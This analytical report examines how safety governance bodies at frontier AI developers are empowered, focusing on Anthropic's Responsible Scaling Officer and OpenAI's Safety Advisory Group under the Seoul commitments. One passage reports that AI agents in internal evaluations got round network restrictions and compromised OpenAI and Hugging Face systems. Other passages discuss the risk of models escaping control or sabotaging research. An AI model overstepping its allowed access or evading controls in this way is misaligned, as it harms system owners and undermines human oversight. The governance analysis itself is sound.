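# Internal safety governance bodies in frontier AI developers' safety frameworks

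## What the Seoul signatories promised, and how to measure a body's power

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have assigned certain people to handle severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or escaping its developer's control. At one company, a single employee does much of this job. At others, it falls to a group of executives, a research council or a committee of the board of directors. These officers and groups are internal safety governance bodies. The public knows of them mostly through documents the companies wrote themselves, most of which followed a promise the companies made in Seoul in May 2024.

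### The promise

The British and South Korean governments co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit and on 21 May 2024 announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary pledges by AI developers. Sixteen organisations signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. On 7 February 2025 officials added four more to the list on the UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to twenty. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI.

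AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, gives the full text of the eight numbered commitments. In the first five, the companies promise to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds, set out what they will do when a model reaches one, and keep improving at all of this. The fourth is the strictest, because it commits a company not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

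In Commitment VI, which is one sentence long, the signatories promise to adhere to the first five commitments, "including by developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks", and to give people roles, responsibilities and enough resources for the work.

The sentence mentions no officer, committee or board. It gives nobody the right to stop anything, and it includes no test for whether resources are "sufficient" or a review "continuous". A company that appointed one employee to write an annual memo could argue that it had complied. Some of this vagueness was probably unavoidable, because the signatories range from Google to a start-up and no single committee structure would suit both. But the wording lets each signatory decide how much power its safety staff will have.

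Two further commitments concern openness, and both are qualified. Under commitment VII, the companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the first six, except where disclosure would raise risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Under commitment VIII, they must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks and in checking whether the company follows its own framework, so a company that allows no outside checks can comply by saying so.

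The text gives nobody the power to enforce the commitments, and the precedent was discouraging. Four developers had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, to open their systems to testing before deployment. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites reporting from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute the agreed access.

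The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories without a framework, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The difference is IBM and Samsung. According to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

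### What a frontier safety framework is

A frontier safety framework is a published document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses severe risks from its most capable models and who decides what to do about them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy of this kind appeared that September. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework.

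Most frameworks use if-then rules. The company defines a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a formal decision. It then tests whether its models reach that threshold. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI may then deploy the model only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

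Words like "meaningful" and "sufficiently" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever applies such a rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks and some provision for accountability in all twelve. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because METR counted stated intentions, which range from a four-member governance board at G42 to a single executive at Cohere, where the chief executive delegates the final say on safety to the chief scientist. In its *Issue Brief* on the components of such frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, advises firms to specify their oversight mechanisms and, where appropriate, any special approvals needed to change the framework.

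### The decisions a body might control

It makes little sense to ask whether a safety body is powerful without asking over what. Five decisions matter most:

1. whether a model has crossed a capability threshold;
2. whether the safeguards are good enough for a model that has;
3. whether the company's own staff and automated systems may use the model internally;
4. whether the company releases it;
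5. whether the framework itself changes.

Release attracts attention because the public can see it, but earlier choices may already have settled the matter. If evaluators and executives conclude that a model falls short of a threshold, nobody has to ask about the safeguards that threshold would have required. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper on who holds authority inside AI companies, describes release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. It argues that companies should record the earlier ones too, including decisions to class incidents as minor.

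Events in 2026 showed why internal use belongs on the list. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A committee whose authority began only at release would have had no decision to make during that time.

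The power to change the framework is easy to overlook, but it matters because an edit can remove a question that a reviewer would otherwise have had to answer. xAI's framework is an example. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, exceeded them on tests of cyber capability. The final version of the framework, in August, no longer had those thresholds, though this sequence does not prove that xAI dropped them because of Grok 4.

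### Five kinds of power

For each decision, a body may hold one or more of the following powers, or none.

| Power | What the holder may do | What happens if management disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be informed | Receive reports, before or after the decision | Management goes ahead |
| Advisory power | Recommend a decision that someone else may reject | Management goes ahead, over an objection |
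| Approval power | Decide, so that a model may not go ahead without consent | The model waits |
| Power to delay or reverse | Hold back or undo a decision that management has already made | The decision stands until the holder acts |
| Power to amend | Change the framework, including the thresholds and the body's own role | Management must follow the new text, unless it can amend the text too |

Approval power and the power to delay or reverse a release can both keep a model off the market. A body with approval power can block a model by doing nothing, while a body that can only delay or reverse has to find out in time, meet, agree and then act against a launch that is already under way. A committee of part-time directors may have the full legal right to do that but seldom be able to in practice.

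*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines whether an ethics board's decisions can bind a company, and its analysis also applies to safety bodies. A board of employees can hardly make legally binding decisions, because senior management or the directors can disband it. A separate legal entity can bind the company by contract, but a company that defies it faces at most liability for breach. The contract must also settle whether anyone may override the board. One option in the paper is to let the directors do so if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did. Approval power that a company grants to its own staff is therefore a rule the company has set for itself and can withdraw, though it may work well for years.

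Advisers can still exert pressure by publishing their objections or resigning, and other employees can threaten to leave. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues count the episode as a failure because it effectively ended the board.

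Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a stricter test. They ask who can stop a system, and recommending a stop or requesting a delay does not count. That seems right as a definition of control, but it is too blunt for describing the bodies that now exist, because an objection can change a decision without anyone needing to stop the system. They concede this in the same paper, where the figure they find most telling is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge.

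### One release, several versions

A hypothetical company is about to release a model. Its evaluators report that the model gives novices real help making a known pathogen. An advisory group of senior staff reads the report, concludes that the model has crossed the company's threshold and that its filters are too easy to evade, and recommends waiting a month. The chief executive thinks the group has misread the tests and releases the model on Thursday. The following Tuesday, she sends a board committee a summary that includes the group's objection.

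The group used its advisory power but was overruled. The chief executive held approval power over the threshold, the safeguards and the release. On these facts, the committee had a right to be informed.

Now suppose the framework also lets the committee reverse a release, and on Tuesday it orders the model's withdrawal. If the model runs on the company's own servers, engineers can switch it off, and the damage is limited to whatever users did in five days. If the company has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, copies are already on other people's machines and the order achieves very little. For an open release, then, the power to reverse a decision after being notified of it is little more than a right to be informed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that where a decision cannot be undone, control exists only if someone can prevent it beforehand.

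Small changes to the rules would have led to different results. If the chief executive had been required to notify the committee on Monday, the committee could have delayed the launch. If she had needed the advisory group's consent, she would have had to hold the model back while she tried to persuade the members or replaced them. And if she had been able to amend the framework alone, she could have raised the threshold on Wednesday, and the group would have had no breach to object to.

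A company could describe every one of these versions by saying that the safety group reviews, leadership decides and the board oversees. Stelling and colleagues found that procedures for go/no-go decisions scored highest of all the decision-making elements they assessed, with ten of the twelve companies earning at least half marks. Yet they also conclude that it is not clear who has final decision or veto rights. Such wording may explain how both findings can hold, since a framework can set out the steps for ordinary cases without specifying whose view prevails in a dispute.

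### Four grades of outside knowledge

A reader knows everything about the invented company. About a real one, outsiders know much less, and it helps to grade what they know.

The lowest grade is a power *stated* in a document. Most public knowledge of these bodies is of this kind. It includes the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave for risk governance, which ranged from 7% to 49% with a median of 20%. They note that they scored documents, and that a company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's properties and test results), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a broader hazard, known from research on organisations, that a committee can lend a company legitimacy without influencing what it does.

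Outsiders know more about a governance body when the developer names its members. They can then see whether the people who are supposed to challenge the chief executive also report to her, and they know whom to question afterwards. G42 lists only the four posts that make up its governance board, which tells readers the members' positions in the company but not who they are.

A particular decision may also be *recorded*, including what the body recommended, who decided, and when. This is the first grade at which anyone can see a power in use. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". They would rather read a company's admission that it has never stopped anything than another description of a process. They point to the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never used the strongest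 before the bank collapsed in 2023. A count of stops can mislead, however, because many stops may reflect either vigilant reviewers or poor work earlier on.

The highest grade is a decision that an outsider has checked, with access to material the company does not publish. The scope of the check matters. For example, Anthropic's policy that took effect in May 2025 promised a roughly annual outside review of whether the company had followed its procedures, but not of whether the outcomes were sound. The grades need not be met in order. A company can publish a detailed account of one decision without naming anyone who took part, and a body may have a recorded decision on a release while its say over internal use exists only on paper.

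Developers may soon face more checking. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported on 30 September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. It is voluntary, like the Seoul pledges, and centres on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a path to self-regulation that leaves other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the developers agreed in early December to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. These hires would move a decision into the highest grade only if an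 auditor examined that particular decision and made its findings public.

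## A single accountable officer: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

One Anthropic employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), is responsible for carrying out the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The officer makes the most important decisions together with the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them, so it is unclear whether the officer could stop Amodei from releasing a model.

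### From reporting to deciding

The post began as a reporting job. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to designate a member of staff to make sure it carried out its commitments. Each quarter this person would report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body outside Anthropic's management that helps choose its directors, "explicitly noting any deficiencies in implementation", and would report substantial failures sooner. The officer did not approve models. If a model in training turned out to have already passed the next danger level, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights and convene a group to decide whether to delete them. Anthropic specified only two members of that group, the chief executive and the chief information security officer.

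A reporting role made sense because the first policy left relatively little to decide. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic tied each level of capability to required safeguards and committed to pause if it could not implement them in time. Someone had to check that the company was following these rules, which were meant to determine what it should do.

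On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, changed a test of autonomy without updating the policy, ran some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and did not design the tests in one domain to provide the safety margin it had promised. The company judged that all four posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. The officer was responsible for catching such lapses, but Anthropic presents the findings as the company's own review and does not mention the officer.

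Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in October 2024, made the rules more flexible. Until then, Anthropic had relied on tests specified in advance and approved by the board. Under the new version, staff would argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold, and someone had to judge whether the argument was good enough. The policy gives the Responsible Scaling Officer seven duties, including approving "relevant model training or deployment decisions", interpreting the policy, and promptly telling the board about any noncompliance that poses a material risk. The list no longer includes the quarterly implementation report to the board and the trust.

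The officer could also make some decisions alone. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required comprehensive testing of a model if its performance on automated tests had jumped by a large enough amount, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. The officer could order the testing even when neither condition applied. If a model came out just below a threshold, the officer could limit its further training until stronger safeguards were ready.

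When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it promised new measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The results for the officer were mixed. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the officer six duties instead of seven, because it makes the company in general responsible for telling the board about serious noncompliance. The current edition, version 3.4 (2026), also no longer includes the officer's freedom to order extra testing or limit training. That edition took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the latest when it updated its policy page on 2 December.

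The decisions that the officer shares with the chief executive became broader. Under version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the two had to decide whether Anthropic had shown that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. If it had not, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and upgrade its safeguards. Under version 3.4, they decide whether an assessment of the company's overall risks is adequate and whether its plans should go ahead, but fewer consequences follow automatically from their decisions.

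| Version | The officer's part in decisions about models | When the board and the trust hear |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Reports on whether the company is keeping its commitments | Every quarter, or sooner after a substantial failure |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | Decides with the chief executive on thresholds, safeguards and deployment | After the decision, but before the company acts on it |
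| 3.4 (July 2026) | Decides with the chief executive on the risk assessment and the plans that depend on it | Promptly after the two approve it |

### Who has held the post

Two of Anthropic's co-founders have served as Responsible Scaling Officer. Silicon Republic's *Anthropic updates policy to address AI risks* reported in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, was taking over from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer. Both men held the role alongside another executive job, and Kaplan's presumably involves directing some of the research that produces the models he has to judge.

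Kaplan is probably still the officer, though the public documents do not confirm it. Anthropic does not name the officer in the policy, and the changelog, which runs to July 2026, records no handover after his appointment. It did not record the 2024 handover either, so the lack of a later entry is weak evidence that he still holds the role.

Kaplan's status as a co-founder may give him more independence than the post itself does. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, although the trust will elect a majority of the directors. Amodei would find it much harder to push aside a fellow founder who shares in that control than an ordinary employee, but the RSP doesn't require the next officer to be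 a founder. As a co-founder, Kaplan also presumably owns a good deal of Anthropic's stock, which ties him to the company's fortunes.

### The six duties

Anthropic lists six duties in version 3.4 and adds that the list is not exhaustive.

1. **Proposing updates to the policy, as needed.** The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The officer therefore has a part in the power to amend but cannot change a word alone.
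2. **Approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.** On its face this is approval power, and it is the most important item on the list. Anthropic does not define which decisions are "relevant".
3. **Reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy.** A partnership to distribute a model is the example given. Reviewing is weaker than approving, and there is no rule for a contract that fails the review.
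4. **Overseeing implementation, including the allocation of sufficient resources.** This closely matches the promise about resources in the Seoul commitments. It does not come with a budget or a minimum number of staff.
5. **Receiving and addressing reports of possible noncompliance.** Staff can also report to an executive who does not answer to the RSO, and a board member is among the recipients if the complaint is about the RSO.
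6. **Making judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy.**

The last duty can have large consequences. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research because discussion had raised the question of whether the company would cross it if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other sources of progress declined, so that overall progress stayed level. Anthropic decided that it would not and rewrote the text accordingly. A question like this may first reach the officer as a matter of interpretation, and the answer determines whether any of the stricter commitments apply.

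The RSO can also decide, without the chief executive, that a risk report is "significantly redacted", meaning that the sensitive passages Anthropic removes before publication would leave outside researchers unable to judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the board and the trust can each make the same finding. The finding requires Anthropic to commission an external review, but only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research.

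### How a Risk Report gets approved

Since February 2026, the officer has exercised judgment mainly on the Risk Report, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify them. The company must publish one every three to six months. Anthropic sets out an ordinary four-step procedure.

First, the company's own experts assess the risks and write a draft. The draft covers how a model might cause a catastrophe, the evidence about its capabilities and behavior, the safeguards, and the remaining risk.

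Next, Anthropic gathers internal feedback to find weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence. It will "usually" ask trusted outsiders too. When the procedure began in February, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would do this work. Version 3.4 no longer includes that phrase and only requires the company to "solicit" comprehensive feedback. People who did not write the draft may well still provide it, but the policy no longer requires that.

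The draft and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the RSO, who judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They can approve a report over commenters' objections.

After approving the report, the two must promptly send their decision to the board and the trust, along with the report and the internal feedback. Including the feedback is a useful precaution because directors can see what the critics wrote as well as what management concluded, but they see it only after the decision. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead with a deployment, which gave them at least a brief chance to object. Under the current procedure, the board and the trust have their own approval power only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on Anthropic adding little to the risk other developers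 already cause.

The procedure is also limited to Risk Reports, which Anthropic does not publish with each new model. A model released between reports may need its own published analysis if it is significantly more capable than its predecessors, but Anthropic does not expressly require the four steps for that analysis. The officer's authority over such a release comes from the general duty to approve relevant decisions. For some models that the company uses only internally, the next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to deploy them and whether that decision still looks reasonable.

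### What the policy leaves open

Under version 3.4, "the CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination", but Anthropic does not explain what happens if they cannot agree. For example, the RSO might think a draft report understates the chance that a model would sabotage the company's own research, while the CEO thinks the draft is fine.

The natural reading is that both the RSO and Amodei must consent, which gives the RSO a veto. The officer's duty is to approve decisions, and that requires the power to block them. But the officer is a member of staff and Amodei runs the company, so in practice he might make the decision himself and note the officer's objection. The RSO would then have only advisory power. Earlier wording does not resolve this. In 2025, Anthropic promised to follow the judgment of the RSO "or" the chief executive where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, but did not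 say whose judgment prevailed if they differed.

A deadlock would not automatically reach anyone else either. The duty to inform the board and the trust begins once the two have approved a report, so it would not apply to a report that the officer refuses to sign. The officer could still contact a director. But the current list of duties omits both the officer's regular reporting line to the board, which existed in 2023, and the duty to warn the board of serious noncompliance, which replaced it in 2024.

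The policy is equally unclear about how the RSO is appointed and removed. It describes the RSO as "a designated member of staff" but does not specify who designates the officer. It sets no qualifications or term of office, and it does not bar the officer from holding another job. It does not require the board to approve an appointment or dismissal, or anyone to announce one. If the chief executive can replace the officer at will, he can get around a veto by appointing someone else.

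The RSO has the same protections as other employees. Anthropic promises to protect people who report noncompliance from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. An RSO who resigned in protest could therefore explain why. But the promise about retaliation does not clearly cover an RSO who refuses to approve a model, because that is different from reporting a breach of the policy. The RSO might get around this by filing a report that approval would itself breach the policy, though that would be a strange step for the person in charge of interpreting the policy.

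### Three decisions

Anthropic used to sort its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, all its models were at ASL-2. Later that month it activated ASL-3, a stricter set of measures to stop people from using a model to make weapons and to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing it. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Kaplan, had to decide whether the safeguards met the standard and share their decision with the board and the trust before going ahead. The rules don't show what either man argued or whether they agreed from the start.

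Under Anthropic's procedure, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the company's safety standards and also judge whether it has met them. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle a model's weights. The company argued that the main danger was large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the risk much. That may be right, but the board's approval of the new wording was the only formal check between the two officers' proposal and their judgment of whether the company met the revised standard.

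Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at the point where a model could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher working remotely. A model that crossed it would require ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the dangers of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that "our determination is that Claude Opus 4.6 does not cross this threshold". It did not say who had made the determination, though the policy again assigned it to the chief executive and the RSO.

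In the same note, Anthropic conceded that it was becoming harder to rule out the threshold with confidence, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had earlier promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This was a sensible response to the uncertainty, because it gave outsiders some of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. But it matters more who made an assessment when the assessment is more subjective, and "our" gives very little indication of who that was. Two weeks later, the company replaced the policy, including this threshold.

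According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company was holding back its newest model and limiting employees' use of it. He wrote that without better safeguards, the model was more likely to help bad actors or take unauthorised actions such as hacking. The delay gives researchers six more weeks, but he wrote that it could last longer if their progress by January was unsatisfactory. He added that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models.

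This is the clearest evidence of restraint among the three decisions, since Anthropic gave up revenue and limited its own researchers' access to a model. It reveals almost nothing about the RSO, because Johnson attributes the decision to Amodei and the company and does not mention the officer. The officer may have demanded the delay, agreed to it or heard about it afterwards. It is also unclear whether the RSP played any part, because the company can pause for its own reasons, as the policy has stated explicitly since April 2026.

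Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on its developers, who must be "willing (or required) to hold it back" if they see signs of trouble. The November delay is evidence that Amodei was willing. An officer with a veto would matter most when he was unwilling, and he is not known to have been unwilling in any of these three decisions.

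### Is one officer a good idea?

A single officer makes responsibility clear, at least inside the company. Engineers know whose approval they need, and a director who wants to know why a test was skipped knows whom to ask. On a committee, each member can assume that someone else has checked the details. Anthropic gives up some of this clarity by having the officer decide jointly with the chief executive, and more by announcing the results as "our determination". People outside the company cannot hold the officer to account for a decision without knowing what the officer decided.

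One officer can also act quickly. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the RSO could approve temporary measures, such as blocking certain answers or switching users to a weaker model for some subjects. They had to share the plan with the board and the trust but did not have to wait for either to meet. This speed is valuable when a dangerous flaw needs an urgent response. However, the same two people can approve a release just as quickly, and a slower procedure might be safer for that decision.

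Choosing a scientist also makes sense because much of the work is judging whether a test has measured what a model can really do. The February 2026 decision suggests that this is getting harder. A lawyer or a part-time director would probably have to rely on someone like Kaplan for those judgments.

The main objection is that an executive who helps build the models is judging whether they are safe to build and sell. Even if he is honest, he may find the reassuring interpretation of an ambiguous result a little more persuasive than an outsider would. Anthropic acknowledges the pressure when it writes that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It holds external reviewers of its Risk Reports to a much stricter standard. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, which would rule out a co-founder with stock in the company, or a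 close personal relationship, such as a family tie, with anyone who works there.

Anthropic could answer that the RSO was meant to be an insider, and that independence comes from other people: the staff who comment on a draft, the at least 200 employees who see the full final report, the board, the trust and any external reviewers. This is a reasonable division of labour, and it probably discourages careless approvals. Its weakness is that only the chief executive and the RSO can withhold consent in the ordinary procedure. The board, the trust and most of the employees see the result after the two have approved it, and a full external review is required only in narrow circumstances or when the trust asks for one.

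Anthropic could appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer who has no other job and reports to the board. That would remove much of the conflict of interest, though this person might know less about the models and have less influence over the people who build them. A smaller change would be to keep a senior scientist in the post and require that any disagreement with the chief executive go to the board, with the officer's reasons, before the company deploys the model.

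## An advisory group that executives may overrule: OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence on a model's most dangerous abilities but only gives advice about its release, whereas Anthropic's officer has a duty to approve models. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, may reject the SAG's recommendation or decide without one. The SAG does settle some earlier questions itself, such as whether OpenAI's framework covers a particular model.

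### How the group changed between 2023 and 2025

OpenAI (2023) set up the SAG in December 2023, in a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The group would draw on expertise from across the company. A separate Preparedness team would test models, forecast risks and send a monthly report to the group, the company's leadership and the board. The SAG would assess cases that needed a decision, and its chair would forward them to leadership with proposed next steps and share them with the board. OpenAI (2025) began its account of frontier risk with this framework when it reported on its summit promises, including those from Seoul.

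In the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI now describes the SAG as an internal, cross-functional group of its leaders. Leadership appoints the members and the chair, and may reappoint members after their one-year terms. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so the chair could apparently settle a recommendation even if most members disagreed. OpenAI does not name the members in either version or say how many there are. The SAG is separate from the Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of outside cyber defenders that OpenAI was planning in December 2025, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*.

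The group's basic role stayed the same in 2025. Most of the changes concerned the information and checks around it.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Leadership appoints members in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints members |
| Reports to the SAG | Monthly, from the Preparedness team | One for each model the framework covers |
| What the board receives | The SAG's cases, and documents it need not ask for | "Visibility into processes", and any reports its safety committee requires |
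| Emergency drills | The SAG calls for them, ideally at least once a year | OpenAI gives drills lower priority |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the test results | Outsiders test some models, if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible |
| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards scores "medium" or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |

OpenAI said that it was releasing models more often and needed methods that could keep pace, and that continuous adversarial testing would be more durable than drills. The change to appointments may mean little, because OpenAI had described consulting the board as normal for important roles. The end of the monthly report probably matters more, because the report gave the group and the directors a regular account of emerging risks even when no release was pending.

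OpenAI promises to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but it does not appear to have published a third version by early December 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks should precede large training runs. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework, including those to the group's own terms of reference, and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides.

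### Who counts as "OpenAI Leadership"

The framework defines "OpenAI Leadership" as "the CEO or a person designated by them". That one person makes the final decision on whether to release a model, accepts any risk that remains after safeguards, and provides the resources to carry out the framework. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

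OpenAI does not require the chief executive to announce whom they designate to approve releases, and it does not bar executives who run research or sell products from that role. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the framework who approved a particular release or whether that person had a commercial target to meet.

### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as major internal agents that substantially advance the state of the art. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision.

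Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. Staff put the results, along with anything that might affect how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the SAG.

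The SAG may conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or it may ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a study by an outside laboratory. Test scores inform the SAG's decision but do not determine it. A model could score above the cutoff on a badly designed test, or below it because the testers did not try hard enough.

If the SAG decides that the model has reached High, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the model could contribute to severe harm, match each to a safeguard, give evidence that the safeguards work, and estimate the remaining risk. The SAG also considers similarly capable models that other developers have already released. It can then recommend deployment, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions for release.

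OpenAI asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating severe risks. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI also described pausing development or deployment as a last resort. The instruction is reasonable for a group that reviews many launches, but it may encourage members to look for conditions that would let a model go ahead before they consider whether it should.

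The SAG's recommendation goes to the chief executive or the designee, who approves or rejects it. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but does not expressly require leadership to record why it rejected the advice. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for going ahead but does not promise to publish the SAG's recommendation, so an accurate public explanation could omit that the SAG had objected.

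Leadership does not have to wait for the SAG either. OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by taking too long over its review. If a severe risk develops suddenly, OpenAI can ask the group to process a report urgently while the chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. This gets advice to leadership sooner, but it does not allow the chair to suspend a model.

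### What the group can settle alone

The SAG approves OpenAI's threat models, which describe how a particular capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI derives its capability thresholds from these models, and small changes in a threshold can decide whether an AI model crosses it. In 2023, an AI model could reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In 2025, OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which a model can satisfy without being able to break into all software.

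The group can also order deep dives and seek independent expert opinions on the evidence it receives. It is less clear whether its judgment that a model has or has not crossed a threshold is binding. OpenAI writes that the SAG "decides on next steps" and may "determine" that a model has crossed a threshold, but it also gives leadership all final decisions, so leadership could presumably overrule the group on this too.

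Leadership has much less reason to overrule a reassuring finding than a worrying one, because a model rated below High usually needs no Safeguards Report for that risk. A wrongly reassuring finding is therefore likely to stand unless a director, an employee or an outside tester challenges it, while an overcautious one would delay a product and attract attention immediately.

### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

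In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework assigns legal responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee the relevant risks for EU purposes. The legal department manages updates, and material changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board "for oversight".

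The SAG has a small role here. Its recommendations inform the company's written justification for accepting a model's risks, outside experts may help it assess a deployment, and it may propose changes to the document. OpenAI refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who governs deployment. The document does not repeat how leadership chooses the group's members or that leadership can overrule them. It states that a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, without specifying who approves it.

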